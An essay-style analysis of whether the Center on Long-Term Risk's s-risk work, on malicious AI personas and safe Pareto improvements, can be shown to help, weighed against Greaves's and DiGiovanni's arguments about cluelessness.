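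Outcome robustness is about whether the world would be better if someone pushed the thing they are trying to change in the intended direction and altered nothing else. DiGiovanni gives the example of whether humans or misaligned AI settle space. He thinks this fails the test because each category covers so many different futures that it is unclear which is better.

Implementation robustness requires an intervention to move its target in the right direction without side effects that outweigh the benefit. DiGiovanni mentions that AI safety work might make companies complacent, which would raise the risk of an AI takeover. It might also avert a takeover but leave humanity more exposed to another cause of extinction, such as a war between great powers with new weapons. He warns that it is easy to check one of these conditions and forget the others.

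The distinctions are useful because evidence bears on them very unequally. Applied to CLR's work on malicious personas, they give something like this:

| Question | Answer for malicious personas | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Would less malice in AI systems be good, other things equal? | Very plausible | Argument only |
| Does the technique reduce malice? | Often on standard tests, less clearly on unusual prompts | Experiments on today's models, if later ones resemble them |
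| Does it leave other things no worse? | Unknown, and complacency is one worry | Partly, by watching how companies respond |

CLR's experiments address the middle row. They are good evidence there, but a hundred more of them would not answer the other two questions.

In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to spend 2026 identifying the conditions under which others could safely apply its work on personas and safe Pareto improvements. It also planned to monitor "which real-world developments would signal readiness for intervention", but did not name any. It hoped to hire one researcher to continue the agenda.

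Some candidate signals follow from CLR's other work. For personas, a signal might be evidence that a character a model acquires early survives heavy reinforcement learning later, since there would otherwise be little point in shaping it early. For safe Pareto improvements, the signal might be an answer to whether agents that expect one make more aggressive demands, together with companies starting to let their AI agents make binding commitments to one another. Some of these signals could arrive too late. For example, developers may have settled how their AI agents bargain by the time those agents are making binding commitments. A list of signals would be more useful if it also gave a date or an event after which CLR would act or give up even if the signals had not appeared.

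It is unclear whether progress on strategic readiness is a better proxy than papers or adoptions. It does concern the right quantity, the probability that an idea helps. But a framework for judging interventions is also an output, and CLR cannot check its accuracy against past cases because no s-risk intervention has a known result. In the example above, CLR's assessments would have to be right more than 65% of the time to beat a doubling of uptake, and nobody knows whether they are.

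The research would look more like a test if it had led CLR to drop or postpone work that staff wanted to do, because outsiders would then know that it could produce an unwelcome answer. CLR's decision to ask less of AI companies on safe Pareto improvements may be such a case, though outside advice could also explain it. CLR could report how many proposals it has assessed and how many it has rejected without revealing what they were. Even then, a rejected proposal might have been a good one. For now, strategic readiness is an unverified output, though it is aimed at a more important question than most of the others.

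### The case that nobody can know the direction

Some philosophers doubt that this kind of research could succeed. In her 2016 article *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless kind of ignorance about the future from a troubling one.

Greaves's harmless case is helping an old lady across the road. The delay changes when passers-by meet, which children they conceive and what those children go on to do. These effects do not fade over time, and they do not cancel out in reality. She compares them to a random walk, in which the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. But for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Before the event, these possibilities therefore cancel out in the expected difference between helping and walking on.

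The troubling kind, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, has no such symmetry. There are some reasons to think that one action would systematically lead to better consequences, different reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is bed nets, which save children's lives but also change the size of future populations. There are serious arguments that this change is good and serious arguments that it is bad, and because they are not symmetrical, nobody can assume that they balance.

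Work on s-risks fits this description closely. The hope that alignment research will prevent AI systems from seizing power rests on quite different considerations from the fear that it will produce near misses.

Greaves explores the idea that a person in this position should have a set of probability functions, containing all those that the evidence fails to rule out, rather than a single probability for each claim. If the evidence in the example above allows any probability between 0.40 and 0.65 that an adopted idea helps, the expected reduction ranges from −0.4 to 0.6 units. Under the more permissive of the rules she considers, an action is acceptable unless some alternative is better according to every function in the set, so promoting the idea and leaving it alone are both acceptable. Doubling uptake widens the range to between −0.8 and 1.2, which gives no more reason to promote the idea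 than before.

Greaves is tentative about this, and allows that the right response may be to settle on one probability and act on it. DiGiovanni goes much further. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, presents an argument with three premises:

1. To justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It is not enough that the action seems sensible.
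2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason in either direction. A precise expected value would be arbitrary, and so would a forced best guess.
3. Our understanding of how any two actions affect the whole cosmos is in fact that coarse.

He concludes that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other.

The first premise rules out appeals to rules of thumb unless someone can explain why following the rule tends to have good consequences. The second depends on a difference between uncertainty and what DiGiovanni calls unawareness. A roulette player is uncertain which number will come up but knows what each one would mean for them. Someone trying to influence the next billion years can describe the possible outcomes only in broad categories such as "AI takes over", and has not thought of some at all.

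In support of the third premise, DiGiovanni points out that nobody has experience of superintelligence or of a civilisation spread across space. People may also be more likely to think of the possibilities they find interesting. And altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what was good, which suggests they will discover more. In a comment in August 2026, he wrote that people are probably clueless at present about how any two actions compare, though much better evidence and theories might change this.

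The argument does not undermine other reasons for acting, such as being honest because honesty is right or helping a suffering neighbour out of compassion. But CLR and CRS justify their work mainly by its expected effect on all future suffering, and if DiGiovanni is right, that justification fails. He still thinks the argument is worth discussing. He suggests that someone who admits they work on AI risk only because nobody has offered anything better will be more open to changing course than someone who believes they have weighed up all the consequences.

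A charity that gives out bed nets can set aside the consequences about which everyone is clueless and count the lives it saves. CLR and other organisations trying to prevent astronomical suffering cannot, because those are the consequences they exist to influence. DiGiovanni accepts that people who reject his first premise by setting such consequences aside should arguably prioritise causes with near-term benefits.

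### Are best guesses good enough?

The simplest reply is that people have to act, so they should use their best estimate, however rough. On this view, if CLR's staff think an idea is 55% likely to help, they should promote it, just as a doctor with two uncertain treatments chooses the one that looks slightly better. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose does not give people an impartial reason to choose one option over the other.

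Some philosophers add that a person who leaves options unranked may accept a series of trades, each of which seems permissible, and end up with less than they started with. According to DiGiovanni, this objection assumes that people should make each choice without regard to the choices that led to it, a principle he finds far less plausible than his first premise. He is probably right that someone can avoid the bad trades by remembering what they have already given up. But even if leaving options unranked is coherent, the options facing CLR may still be comparable.

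A stronger version of the best-guess reply is that careful judgements about the long-term future are at least slightly better than chance. People who forecast politics and economics carefully beat chance, and some of that skill may carry over. If so, a best guess is weak evidence about the direction of an effect, which is enough to rank two options when there is no other evidence.

Someone who is right 55% of the time would need about 780 settled cases to have an 80% chance of showing that they do better than a coin flip. There are no settled cases on how interventions affect astronomical suffering. As a partial substitute, DiGiovanni proposes testing forecasting methods in fields where new considerations have often overturned earlier views and in fields where they seldom have, to see which methods hold up as such discoveries become more common. This could show that a method is fragile, but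 to trust one that held up, CLR would still have to assume that the long-term future resembles the fields tested.

A donor who accepts the best-guess reply can believe that wider influence is good, but only because they have already judged that the idea is more likely to help than harm. That judgement does not depend on how many companies adopt the idea.

### Effects that hold across many models

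Another reply is to look for interventions that reduce expected suffering under nearly every set of assumptions. Making powerful AI systems less sadistic is a good candidate. This seems to help whether AI arrives in five years or fifty, and whether one system dominates or many compete. If an intervention reduces expected suffering in every model researchers can build, they may not need to know precisely how probable each model is.

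The difficulty is that researchers can only check the models they have thought of. Suppose the known models together give a 70% chance that an intervention helps, and let *q* be the probability that some undiscovered consideration reverses the verdict. The chance that it helps becomes

$$p' = 0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$$

This stays above 50% until *q* reaches one half. To show that an intervention is worthless, a sceptic therefore needs to show that reversals are at least as likely as not, rather than merely possible.

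Some people argue that unknown considerations should cancel out in expectation because nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction is different from having evidence that the two sides balance. A reader objected in a comment on his essay that if the balance is uneven, we should correct our estimates accordingly. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and that it is unclear what the overall correction should be. He would probably refuse to give *q* a single value. If the evidence is consistent with any value from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance that the intervention helps ranges from 58% to 46%, so it is again unclear whether the intervention is more likely to help or to harm.

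The robustness reply is strongest where a target is narrow and the reasons for caring about it are simple, so it is more convincing for sadism in AI systems than for "better values" or "more cooperation", which could mean many things. But it assumes that the models people have thought of are a fair sample of those that matter. CLR's researchers can't test this assumption by counting how many of them agree or how many scenarios they have studied, especially since many of the researchers learned about the subject from one another.

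### Capacity that others can redirect

The last reply comes closest to what the organisations do. If nobody yet knows what to promote, they can build up knowledge, money and a community of careful people, and decide later. A researcher can change topic, whereas an adopted policy may be hard to reverse. CRS gives building this capacity as its main strategy, and the "indirect" interventions in CLR's 2021 statement are of the same kind.

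In the earlier example, promoting an idea now is worth 0.2 units. Suppose that people in ten years could correctly judge whether it helps or harms 80% of the time, would have the same chance of persuading a company, and would promote it only if it looked good. Waiting for them would be worth 0.7 units if they were certain to be ready in time. But they might learn too late, leave for other causes or lose interest, as some of CLR's staff have already done. If the chance that they are ready in time is below about 29%, waiting is worth less than acting now.

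DiGiovanni thinks that leaving the decision to the future has the same problems as trying to influence events directly. Building capacity has side effects that may outweigh its benefits. A growing movement can attract people who misuse its ideas, and a charity that saves its money may encourage others to delay urgent work. But he acknowledges that people might accept his first two premises and still think that cautious steps, such as saving resources, are justified. In that case, he says, they should take those steps instead of more popular interventions whose justification depends on arbitrary judgements.

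Quiet research and savings seem less likely to cause great harm than a campaign to change how every AI company trains its models. This reply is therefore the most persuasive, but it assumes that future researchers will learn whether the effects are good or bad while they can still act on them, and that they will then use the people and money they inherit to reduce suffering. Counting the people trained or the money saved doesn't test either assumption. A record of past changes of direction would be somewhat better evidence. CLR and CRS could publish a list of the projects and beliefs they have abandoned, with the evidence that persuaded them and what they did with the people and money afterwards.
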